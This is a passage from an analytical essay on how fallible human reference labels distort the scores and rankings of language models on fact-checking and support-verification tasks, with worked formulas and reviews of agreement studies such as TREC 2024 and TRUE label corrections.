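Alpha was 0.894 for groundedness and 0.687 for correctness. All three raters gave the same groundedness score to 35 of 39 answers, but the same correctness score to only 24 of 43. Many of the disagreements about correctness were between 1 and 2, and one rater was a little stricter than the others. Even with so few answers, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap in agreement.

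But the gap nearly disappeared when the same raters scored answers to the same questions from a differently hosted version of the model. Alpha was 0.661 for groundedness and 0.643 for correctness. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the raters more on groundedness for the first set of answers (kappa was 0.400, against 0.144 for correctness), but more on correctness for the second (0.463, against 0.389 for groundedness). Agreement therefore depended on the answers as well as the criterion. A rater can easily score an answer that copies a policy or one that ignores it, but an answer that adds a small inference is harder to score.

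In another part of the study, three annotators chose which of ten passages contained the answer to each question. Alpha was only 0.553, even though this seems like a narrow check. Annotators can still disagree on such a check, for example when two passages each contain part of the answer. Together, these two studies modestly support the idea that people agree more on narrow checks, but they are too small to show how much more. In the second set of chatbot answers, the difference almost disappeared.

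### When people agree more with a model than with each other

Some developers use agreement figures to argue that a model can replace human annotators. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents labeled by subject, page type and other features. To justify using LLMs as the reference for these labels, the company had six people label 1,150 documents in four categories, with two groups of three each labeling half of the documents. Average kappa between two people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Average kappa between a person and one of two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. All six people agreed more with either LLM than with anyone else in their group.

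*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a more factual task. Annotators matched phrases in British car advertisements to the manufacturer's list of features for that car, usually from about 16 options. Kappa was 0.641 between two people and 0.682 between a person and an LLM. The human comparison covers only 108 tasks and the LLM comparison covers 1,301, so the LLM's tasks may have been easier. Ventirozos and colleagues also developed the LLM's instructions on those 1,301 tasks, which may have raised its score. The paper claims only that the LLM is as reliable as an additional human annotator.

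Whether such a result means the model is as accurate as a person depends on how their mistakes are related. Suppose each annotator is right on 80% of yes/no items and all mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree on 68% of items, and a model that is right on 90% agrees with an annotator on 74%. Here, the model's higher agreement reflects its higher accuracy.

Now suppose that everyone, including the model, gets the same 80 of 100 items right. Each of the other 20 is misleading, and annotators give the same wrong answer 70% of the time, while the model gives it every time. On average, an annotator gets 86 items right and the model gets 80. But two annotators agree on about 92 items, while the model and an annotator agree on 94. The model is less accurate than the annotators but agrees with them more than they agree with each other, because it always gives the most popular human answer.

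The car study contains some evidence about which case applies. In 53% of the human comparisons, the two people chose the same features or both chose none. In most of the rest, one person left out a feature that the other included. These omissions look like oversights, which a model could avoid. Ventirozos and colleagues also examined disagreements between the LLM and people on phrases with several matching features, and mostly found human mistakes or features that people had added because they seemed implied. Their examination is better evidence of the LLM's accuracy than the kappa figures, because it involved looking at the items.

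The case is weaker for Essential AI's labels. Its categories include how much reasoning a document contains and what level of education a reader needs, and the boundaries between those labels are vague. The two LLMs had a kappa of 0.81 with each other, higher than either had with any person. They may have applied the definitions more consistently, or they may have had similar tendencies, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

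### What an average can hide

A single agreement figure for a whole dataset also mixes clear items with contested ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings, which covered code summaries, messages explaining a change to a program, and code readability, and grouped the items by how closely raters agreed on them. When six raters judged how well each message explained the reason for a change, alpha was 0.69. But they were unanimous on only 21% of the messages, and alpha on the most contested half was 0.40.

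On that contested half, GPT-4 had no statistically significant lead over people when both were compared with a median score. Its alpha with the raters' median was 0.63, and alpha was 0.57 when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five. Alpha among the raters themselves was only 0.40, but comparing that with GPT-4's 0.63 is unfair, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than one person's score.

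A second problem with contested items is that researchers select them because the raters disagreed, so those raters are bound to look inconsistent, while the model played no part in the selection. He and colleagues tested this on the code summaries, each of which had three human ratings. They used one rating as the "judge" and counted a summary as contested if the other two differed. In ratings of how well the summary covered the code, the human "judge" appeared to beat the other humans by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same comparison. A lead on contested items is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgment, since an ordinary human rating can produce a larger one.

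Across all items, the best model judge from each original study scored below the fairer human baseline in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.03 in one. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. The models also fell short on summaries that all three people had scored identically, so human disagreement can't explain the whole gap.

He and colleagues doubt that quality ratings like these have a single correct value. Their proposed summary score gives little or no weight to contested items. In the ratings of how well messages explained a change, the contested half received 17% of the weight. This makes sense if disagreement means that several ratings are defensible. But on a direct verification task, contested items may be the hard ones, and a score that discounts them would reveal little about whether a model can catch the mistakes that people miss. Reporting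 results separately for each level of agreement is useful for both kinds of task.

### What a kappa threshold certifies

Researchers often judge agreement by a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called its divisions arbitrary, but their labels are still widely used. The last column below gives the accuracy two annotators would need to reach the bottom of each band if they were equally accurate, their mistakes were independent, and half of the items were "yes" and half "no". Under those conditions, kappa = (2a − 1)², where a is each annotator's accuracy.

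| Kappa | Label | Accuracy of each annotator at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 73% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 82% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 89% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 95% |

Even under these favourable conditions, annotators can reach "substantial" agreement while each is wrong on one item in nine. Labels with this error rate may be good enough for a rough comparison of two models, but they are a poor reference for a model that is wrong on only one item in twenty. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy can be lower than the figures in the table.

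Kappa also depends on how common each label is, as the earlier example with 90% agreement showed. In *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, one model agreed with the reference labels for education level on 96% of documents and had a kappa of 0.88, while another agreed on 98% but had a kappa of 0.79. Only the first model meets the threshold for "almost perfect" agreement, even though it agreed with the reference labels less often.

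A common rule for alpha is to rely on values of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. In the study by Farinas and colleagues, the same raters scored the groundedness of two sets of chatbot answers to the same questions. Alpha was at least 0.80 for the first set but below 0.667 for the second. High agreement in one study therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on new material, even when the task and the raters stay the same.

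If each item has one correct answer, at least one of two annotators is wrong whenever they disagree. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, or at least 5% if they agree on 90% of items. Agreement sets no useful maximum on the error rate, because both annotators could be wrong on any item where they agree.

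## What does a score mean when the human reference can be wrong?

If the human makes mistakes, a model's true accuracy can be higher or lower than its score against the human's labels. The size of the possible gap depends on how often the human is wrong, and its direction depends on how many of the human's mistakes the model repeats.

Take a task with two labels and one correct answer per item. Let A be the model's agreement with the human, e the human's error rate, and w the share of items on which both are wrong, known as *shared errors*. With only two labels, two wrong answers to the same item must be the same answer, so every shared error counts as a match. Every item belongs to one of four groups:

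| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | A − w | e − w |
| **Model wrong** | 1 − A − e + w | w |

The model's true accuracy is the sum of the top row:

true accuracy = A + e − 2w

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) uses the same relation, written with error rates, for any two classifiers that choose between two labels.

Since w is between 0 and e, true accuracy lies between A − e and A + e. If a model matches a human on 86% of support checks and the human is wrong on 10%, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. A perfect model shares none of the human's errors, so it scores 1 − e, which is 90% here.

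Resnick and colleagues give an example with exactly that score. The human labels are right on 90% of items, and a classifier matches them on 90%. The classifier could be right on every item, differing from the human labels only where they are wrong. It could also be right on only 80% of items, if it repeated every human mistake and made its own mistakes on another 10%. Labelling more items in the same way would not separate the two cases, because it would give a more precise value for A but no information about w.

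A model can score above 1 − e, where e is the share of human labels that are wrong, only by repeating some of the human's errors. If the human is right on 90% of items and the model matches on 96%, at least 6% of the items are matches on a wrong label, and the model's true accuracy is at most 94%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates from one listener's check of 197 clips that 97.1% of its test labels are right, so a score much above that "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The best model scored 86.13%. If 2.9% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between about 83% and 89%. Three of the listener's 197 verdicts also turned out to be wrong on a second listen.

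### When the less accurate model scores higher

A human reference can rank two models in the wrong order if their values of w are very different. Suppose a human labels 1,000 items and gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 950 | 880 |
| Wrong where the human is also wrong | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong where the human is right | 50 | 30 |
| Right where the human is wrong | 100 | 10 |
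| Matches with the human | 850 | 960 |
| **Score** | **85%** | **96%** |

Model 1 answers 70 more items correctly than Model 2, but its score is 11 points lower. Model 1 gets no credit for 100 correct answers because the human label is wrong on those items, while Model 2 gets credit for 90 wrong answers that match the human's mistakes.

Rearranging the formula gives A = true accuracy − e + 2w. When two models are scored against the same human labels, e is the same for both and cancels out. The gap between their scores is therefore the gap in true accuracy plus twice the gap in shared errors. If both models repeat the same number of human mistakes, the ranking is correct even with a poor annotator. Medical statisticians have found much the same pattern with diagnostic tests. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated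 difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not.

This is more reassuring when comparing two versions of the same model, which probably repeat similar numbers of human mistakes, than when comparing a model trained to imitate a group of annotators with one trained in another way. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate can avoid the problem by determining the correct answers for the items on which the models disagree, because on all the other items of a two-label task, both models are right or both are wrong.

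The formula also shows when a score A underestimates true accuracy. This happens whenever w is less than half of e, which means that the model is right on more than half of the items the human gets wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a version of this for any number of labels and uses it to look for models more accurate than people. The paper combines this result with an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy, which for a large group is close to the square root of the average agreement between two annotators. If annotators agree with each other on 90% of items, the average annotator is right on at most about 95%, as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. A model that scores above 95% would then seem to be more accurate than the average annotator.

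Using this test, Xu and colleagues found that several models that judge sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another, were very probably superhuman. They checked their assumptions on artificial tasks with known answers, but couldn't check them on the real tasks, where the true answers were unknown. Model 2 shows how the test can fail. Its score of 96% would pass, but it is right on only 10 of the 100 items that the human got wrong, so the score overstates its true accuracy of 88%, which is below the human's 90%.

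In *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), models that rated the quality of classroom teaching reached "super-human" results on standard measures, even though the human labels were poor. Methods that allowed for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations, and racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings. Rating teaching quality is not a direct verification task, but a model can also pick up a human bias when it checks facts.

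### Correcting for independent errors

If the model's errors are independent of the human's, an evaluator can replace the range with a single estimate. Independence means that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the items the human gets wrong than on any others. Write a for the model's accuracy and h for the human's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

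Solving for a gives

a = (A + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

With h = 0.90 and A = 0.86, the model's accuracy is a = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The model is therefore more accurate than the annotator, although it seemed less accurate. The estimate lies near the top of the 76–96% range because, if their errors are independent, the model and the human are both wrong on only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the items.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, made this adjustment because accurate labels are expensive and cheap ones may be good enough in large numbers. They assumed that the evaluator knows how often the labeller is wrong and that the labeller and the classifier err independently. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes their method as estimating the true error rate from the apparent one, which is the formula above written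 for errors. Lam and Stork also calculated how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label and found the number "surprisingly low" for realistic error rates. For cases where the errors are not independent, they derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate.

The estimate is sensitive to h. In the example, the same score of 86% would imply a model accuracy of 90% if the human were right on 95% of items instead of 90%, and about 97% if the human were right on 88%. An evaluator who guesses the human's accuracy from a small check can easily be wrong by that much.

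The correction also can't fix a wrong ranking. For a fixed h above 50%, a higher score always gives a higher estimate, so two models scored against the same labels stay in the same order. In the earlier example, the formula gives 94% for Model 1, close to its true 95%, but 107.5% for Model 2. An impossible value that sampling error can't explain at least shows that the errors are not independent or that h is wrong. But a model that shares fewer errors with the labels than Model 2 does can get an estimate that is plausible and still too high.

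### Errors of different kinds

The formula uses one accuracy figure for the human, although people may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. An annotator might overlook many unsupported sentences but seldom reject a supported one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for people who mark a model's answers as correct or incorrect. If they accept a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones, a model with true accuracy a gets the score

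r = sa + f(1 − a)

and therefore

a = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a reviewer accepts 98% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. A model that is right on 90% of items would score 90.2%, since the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. A model that is right on 70% would score 74.6%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15.6, mainly because the weaker model has more wrong answers that the reviewer can accept.

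The values of s and f describe how a reviewer reacts to one model's answers. Another model might make more persuasive mistakes, so that the same reviewer accepts 40% of them. Reusing f for another model assumes that this doesn't happen, and the result is unreliable if it does.

Medicine has long had similar corrections. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three, by Gart and Buck, Staquet and colleagues, and Brenner. All three need known error rates for the reference test and assume *conditional independence*, which means that the reference test and the test being evaluated err independently among patients who have the disease, and separately among those who don't. According to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), an ordinary study without a perfect reference identifies only "apparent" performance,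 which is agreement with the reference test. It also quotes advice from 1988 that researchers should probably not compare two tests they strongly suspect of erring together, unless better methods for measuring the bias become available.

A small annotation error rate can badly distort results for a rare label, even when both kinds of error are equally likely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and an annotator mislabels 5% of the supported sentences and 5% of the unsupported ones. The annotator flags 140 sentences as unsupported, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect model flags only the 100 unsupported sentences, which include 95 of the annotator's 140. Measured against the annotator's labels, the model's accuracy is 95%, but it appears to catch only 68% of the unsupported sentences. If 500 sentences were unsupported and the annotator's error rates stayed the same, it would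 appear to catch 95%.

Recall is the share of positive items that a model finds, and evaluators often like it because it shouldn't depend on how common those items are. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows by simulation that recall can lose this advantage when the reference is imperfect. Foody also found that a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, which researchers have promoted as a trustworthy summary of a classifier's quality. Switching from accuracy to another measure therefore doesn't protect against bad labels.

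### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

The simplest reason to doubt that the model's errors are independent of the human's is that both see the same item. For example, a passage may repeat nearly every word of a sentence but give the figure for a different year. A hurried reader may answer "supported" because the words match, and a model that relies on overlapping words may do the same.

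The correction is less inaccurate when the human and the model merely find the same items hard. Suppose the human and the model are both right on 99% of the easy half of the items, while on the hard half the human is right on 81% and the model on 91%. Overall accuracy is 90% for the human and 95% for the model, as before. If their errors are independent within each half, the score is 86.7% and the correction gives 96%, only one point too high. Suppose instead that 5% of the items are so misleading that both always get them wrong, and that the model makes no other mistakes. With the same overall accuracies, the score is 95% and the corrected accuracy is 106%.

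Evidence is mixed on how often people and language models make the same errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight language models on everyday reasoning problems. Both became inconsistent in similar ways when the wording or framing changed slightly, even by a single word. That would lead to shared errors on any task that contained such prompts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a different pattern in elementary questions about text and images. Models tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while counting objects was easy for people and among the hardest tasks for models. In the final benchmark, models were also slightly less accurate on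 questions that all four human raters had solved (89%) than on questions that three had solved (93%).

These results suggest that human and model errors can be less related than one might fear. However, Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because models failed them, then kept only those that most people could solve, which makes shared difficulty harder to find. Some questions could still mislead both people and models. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four raters named a real treaty. Some of the models' wrong answers likewise accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of a puzzle that the question had changed.

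Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that human and classifier errors are uncorrelated. A classifier may use different features from a person or process them differently, which could make their errors overlap either more or less than they would by chance. They conclude that any strong assumption about how the truth, the human labels and the model's labels are related is likely to mislead.

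The labels alone can't show how often the human and the model share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two readers, each judging pairs of claims of which only one is true. If both readers accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error, and counting such pairs gives a minimum rate of shared error. But if both accept the same claim and reject the other, their verdicts look the same whether they are both right or both wrong. More unlabelled verdicts can't raise the minimum without some assumption about which claims are true. An evaluator who wants to measure w therefore has to establish the truth for some items on which the human and the model agree, because reviewing only their disagreements would miss every shared error.

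### Why a larger panel may not help

Taking the majority vote of several annotators doesn't remove the problem. Resnick and colleagues prove that when a task has a correct answer and all errors count equally, no finite panel always gives a classifier the same score as the truth would. A perfect classifier scores 100% against the truth, but its expected score against a panel of fallible people is lower because the panel may vote for the wrong answer.

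They also calculated the gap for a classifier that is right on 99% of items. If annotators are wrong on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones, the classifier scores 74% against one annotator and 88% against a panel of five. Kappa between these annotators is only 0.25. With much better annotators, whose kappa of 0.82 counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale, the classifier still scores 94% against one of them.

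A larger panel can even reverse a correct ranking. In one of their counterexamples, the items fall into three groups, and two classifiers, here called C and D, have different strengths:

| Share of items | Correct answer | Annotators who are right | C's accuracy | D's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 40% | No | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | Yes | 54% | 80% | 50% |

C is right on 74% of all items and D on 64%. Scored against a single annotator, C is barely ahead, with 61.52% to D's 61.44%. Scored against the majority vote of three annotators, D leads by 63.31% to 63.14%. D overtakes C because the majority vote improves most on the "no" items, where D is better. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 97% on those items, but only from 54% to 56% on the last group, where C is better. D still leads with a panel of five, and C is ahead again with seven.

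The reversal is tiny, and an evaluator would need an enormous test set to detect a lead of 0.17 points. A second counterexample, which uses a score for probabilities instead of accuracy, works only if one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are small but point out that an analyst can't know whether a real task falls in the dangerous range. In the first example, a true lead of 10 points nearly vanishes against one annotator and against three, which may be more worrying than the reversal.

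In these calculations, annotators vote independently and more than half of them are right on every item, so the majority of a large enough panel would almost always be correct. But real annotators can do worse. On the question about the event that never happened, a majority vote of the four raters would have been wrong if the three had named the same treaty. When most people give the same wrong answer, a larger panel makes the wrong label more likely.

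### More accurate models make the problem worse

Most mismatches with a weak model are model errors, but more of them are human errors as models improve. The table shows this for a human who is right on 90% of items, assuming independent errors. The last column applies Lam and Stork's idea of equivalent labels. It gives the number of labels from this person that would produce as precise an estimate as one label that is certain to be right, which is A(1 − A) / [(2h − 1)² a(1 − a)].

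| Model's true accuracy | Score against the human | Share of mismatches where the human is wrong | Human labels equal to one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.0% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 50% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 86.0% | 68% | 4.0 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 92% | 15.2 |

Improving a model's accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four out of five of its errors but raises its score by only 3.2 points. The model still disagrees with the reference on 10.8% of items, and it is right in about eleven out of twelve of those disagreements. The cheap labels that seemed good value for the classifiers of 2003 also lose much of their value, because it takes about 15 of them to replace one perfect label.

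Models have reached this range on some simple tasks. In the final version of *Humanity's First Exam*, a single human rater was right on 90.8% of the 136 original questions, while the five best models averaged between 96% and 98% across those questions and their variants. If the model's and the rater's errors were independent, the best model, at 97.8%, would match one rater on only about 89% of items. The models' lead over the rater is visible because Kelly and colleagues scored the models against established answers rather than a rater's answers.

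A developer who keeps choosing whichever model scores highest against fallible labels may also favour models that share the human's errors. A model can raise its score to 1 − e, where e is the human error rate, by being right more often, but it can score higher than that only by repeating some of the human's mistakes.

### Tasks with more than two labels

With three or more labels, two wrong answers can differ. Suppose the correct label is "partial support", the human chooses "no support" and the model chooses "full support". Both are wrong, but the score correctly counts a mismatch. The formula therefore needs another term. If w is still the share of items on which both are wrong, and c is the share on which both give the *same* wrong label, then

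true accuracy = A + e − w − c

With two labels, c equals w, and the formula and the limits A − e and A + e stay the same. Suppose the score is 86%, the human error rate is 10%, and both the model and the human are wrong on 6% of items. The model's true accuracy is then 84% on a two-label task, and 87% on a three-label task where the two give the same wrong answer on half of those items.

The correction for independent errors hardly changes. If there are k labels and every wrong label is equally likely, then

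A = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) / (k − 1)

With three possible labels, h = 0.90 and A = 0.86 give a = 0.953, compared with 0.95 for two. Su notes that in 2009 Carlotto proposed a rough estimate for tasks with many classes, also for a single labeller with a known error rate.

People choose some wrong answers more often than others, and language models seem to favor the same ones. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) studied 3,202 four-option exam questions. When a model chose a wrong option, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three wrong options. The models were small or medium-sized by current standards, and the questions tested school subjects rather than support for a claim. The result doesn't show whether models failed on the same questions as the students.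 But it suggests that when models and people are both wrong, their answers will match more often than the formula with equally likely wrong labels predicts.

Having more than two possible labels also changes when a score underestimates the model's accuracy. On the items the human gets wrong, the model has to give the correct label more often than it repeats the human's wrong one. Suppose the human is wrong on 100 items, and the model gives the correct label on 40 of them, the human's wrong label on 30, and a different wrong label on 30. The model's score is lower than its true accuracy, even though it is wrong on 60 of these items.

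## How reliably do people check a statement against a given text?

People make many mistakes when they check a sentence against a supplied passage, though this should be one of the easiest direct verification tasks because the annotator already has all the evidence. In three recent studies, reviewers rechecked human labels that conflicted with a language model's output and often judged the model's output correct. They didn't review the labels that agreed with the models, so their counts leave out any errors that people and models share.

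### Human and GPT-4o labels at TREC

For the TREC 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues collected answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. To save money, human judges trained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked each sentence against only the first passage it cited, which was usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. On 22 topics the judges worked from scratch and gave 6,742 labels. GPT-4o gave the same label in 56% of cases. The table shows the percentage of the 6,742 pairs with each combination of labels.

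| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST judge: no support** | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| **NIST judge: partial** | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| **NIST judge: full** | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| **Total** | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.33, which is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Most of the mismatches involve "partial support". In 37% of cases only one side chose that label, while in 7% one side chose "full support" and the other chose "no support". The NIST judge agreed with 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" labels, 66% of its "full support" labels and 33% of its "partial support" labels.

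The unclear middle label explains only part of the disagreement. Merging it with either of the other labels leaves a yes/no question about a paragraph of text, and the two sides still often disagree. They match on 74% of items if we count partial support as no support, and on 75% if we count it as full support.

To find out which side was right, Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent human judge label them from scratch. In the 22 from-scratch topics, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the NIST judge 31% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. If the independent judge was always right and the sample is typical, the NIST judges were wrong on at least 30% of all their labels in those topics, and GPT-4o on at least 22%.

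However, the independent judge was only one person and may have had a different standard. Across the 537 items, this judge chose "full support" for half, the NIST judges chose "no support" for 47%, and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. Judges who read equally carefully but set different boundaries between the labels could produce that pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the NIST judges, but this is weak confirmation because two language models may share tendencies.

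The published examples are better evidence because some of them show clear human mistakes. In one, the NIST judge chose "no support" for a sentence describing Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, as age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. In an example of the opposite mistake, a judge chose "full support" for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up, although the passage contained no support for it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in such cases the judges relied on what they already knew.

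GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and chose "partial support" when a passage only shared a theme with the sentence. At least one of its errors is debatable. In that case, the sentence was that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, and Thakur and colleagues consider "full support" correct. But the published excerpt mentions only one such partner, John Mayer, so a strict reader could defend GPT-4o's answer of "partial support".

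On the other 14 topics, the NIST judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, so their 4,165 labels are not independent of it. Agreement rose to 72%, entirely because mismatches involving "partial support" fell from 37% to 20% of cases. Mismatches between "full" and "no support" stayed at 7% to 8%. The topics also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. When the independent judge reviewed disagreements from these topics, 52% of the new labels matched GPT-4o's and 37% matched the NIST judge's.

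### Why the rankings still agreed

Despite these mismatches, the human and GPT-4o labels ranked the 45 systems in nearly the same order. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same study, reports the agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For systems ranked by how well their citations supported their sentences, tau was 0.88 on the from-scratch topics, so the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. For scores of single answers, tau was 0.47, or agreement on roughly three pairs in four.

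One reason is that each system's score averages about 150 labels, so many individual mistakes cancel out. Another is that the NIST judges were generally stricter than GPT-4o across the systems. If partial support earns half credit, the judges' from-scratch labels average 0.53 and GPT-4o's average 0.64. A difference that affects all systems about equally changes their scores but not their order.

Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2025 track, where the automatic judge was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. The model scored nearly every system higher than the human judges did, but the two rankings were close overall. However, one system ranked 17th by weighted recall under the human judges and sixth under the model. Labels that are good enough to rank dozens of systems can therefore be wrong about a particular system, and they are even less reliable for a single sentence.

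### Wrong labels in four existing datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in labels that other researchers had used as ground truth. They took 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark for judging whether a generated text is factually consistent with a source text. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled each item with four prompts, and Nahum and colleagues averaged the results into a single model label.

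When the models' label differed from the dataset's, two of the paper's authors judged the item independently. They saw the items in random order, without either label, and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Their decision became the corrected label. When the models agreed with the dataset, the original label was kept without review.

| Dataset | Type of text | Models disputed the label | Label was wrong |
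|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, 84 of the 640 labels were wrong, or 13%. The models had disputed 182 labels, and the dataset was right in slightly more than half of those disputes. But when the models were over 95% sure, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The rates are rough because each dataset had only 160 items. Using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, Nahum and colleagues calculate that at least 15.8% of all BEGIN labels and at least 3.0% of all PAWS labels are wrong.

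In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the generated reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels the reply inconsistent. The models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent, and the reviewers also judged it consistent. The reply omits the party and the office, but omitting them doesn't contradict the source.

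Agreement among the original annotators was a poor guide to these error rates. BEGIN reports an alpha of 0.70, and VitaminC reports a kappa of 0.71 on a sample of its data, but Nahum and colleagues found more than twice as many wrong labels in BEGIN as in VitaminC.

Their own reviewers also missed conflicts at first. The two agreed on 76% of the items they labelled before discussion and 93% after. Of the labels they changed during discussion, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one reviewer had found a conflict that the other had missed.

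Crowd workers with little screening did far worse. Three of them checked each of 400 items from the same datasets, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.07). In 38% of the cases where all three called a text consistent, the original and corrected labels were both "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues had already rejected about half of the submissions, mostly for missing, copied or contradictory explanations.

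### What the corrections did to model scores

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from 76% to 73%. On their main measure, which shows how well a model separates consistent from inconsistent texts, DeBERTa-v3 dropped from second to eighth place out of nine models. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them, like Model 2 in the earlier example.

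The improvement for GPT-4 is probably overstated, because GPT-4 helped choose which labels the reviewers saw. The combined model label matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones, but the 85% is right only if every label the models accepted was correct. It is one point too high for every 1% of items on which the models and the dataset were both wrong. GPT-4o, which didn't help choose the items, improved nearly as much, from 74% to 83%, but it may share many of GPT-4's mistakes, so its improvement isn't fully independent evidence.

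### Separating errors from unclear items

Unlike the previous two studies, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted items with no clear answer separately. The researchers assembled 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 published datasets, each with a human label for whether the document supports the statement. They had first used a language model to remove statements that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could refer to anything. This filter removed about 42% of the statements.

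Four language models then checked every pair and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the pairs. For those pairs, GPT-4o mini checked whether the disagreeing model's explanation covered the whole statement, justified each step, and supported the verdict. This left 344 pairs in which a model gave a plausible argument against the human label.

Two of the paper's authors, who could see the model's reasoning, reviewed each of these pairs. They judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. Their answers determined which of three groups each pair went into.

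| Result | What the two reviewers said | Pairs | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Reasoning correct, nothing debatable | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Model error | Reasoning incorrect, nothing debatable | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |
| Ambiguous | Anything else, after correcting reviewers' mistakes | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |

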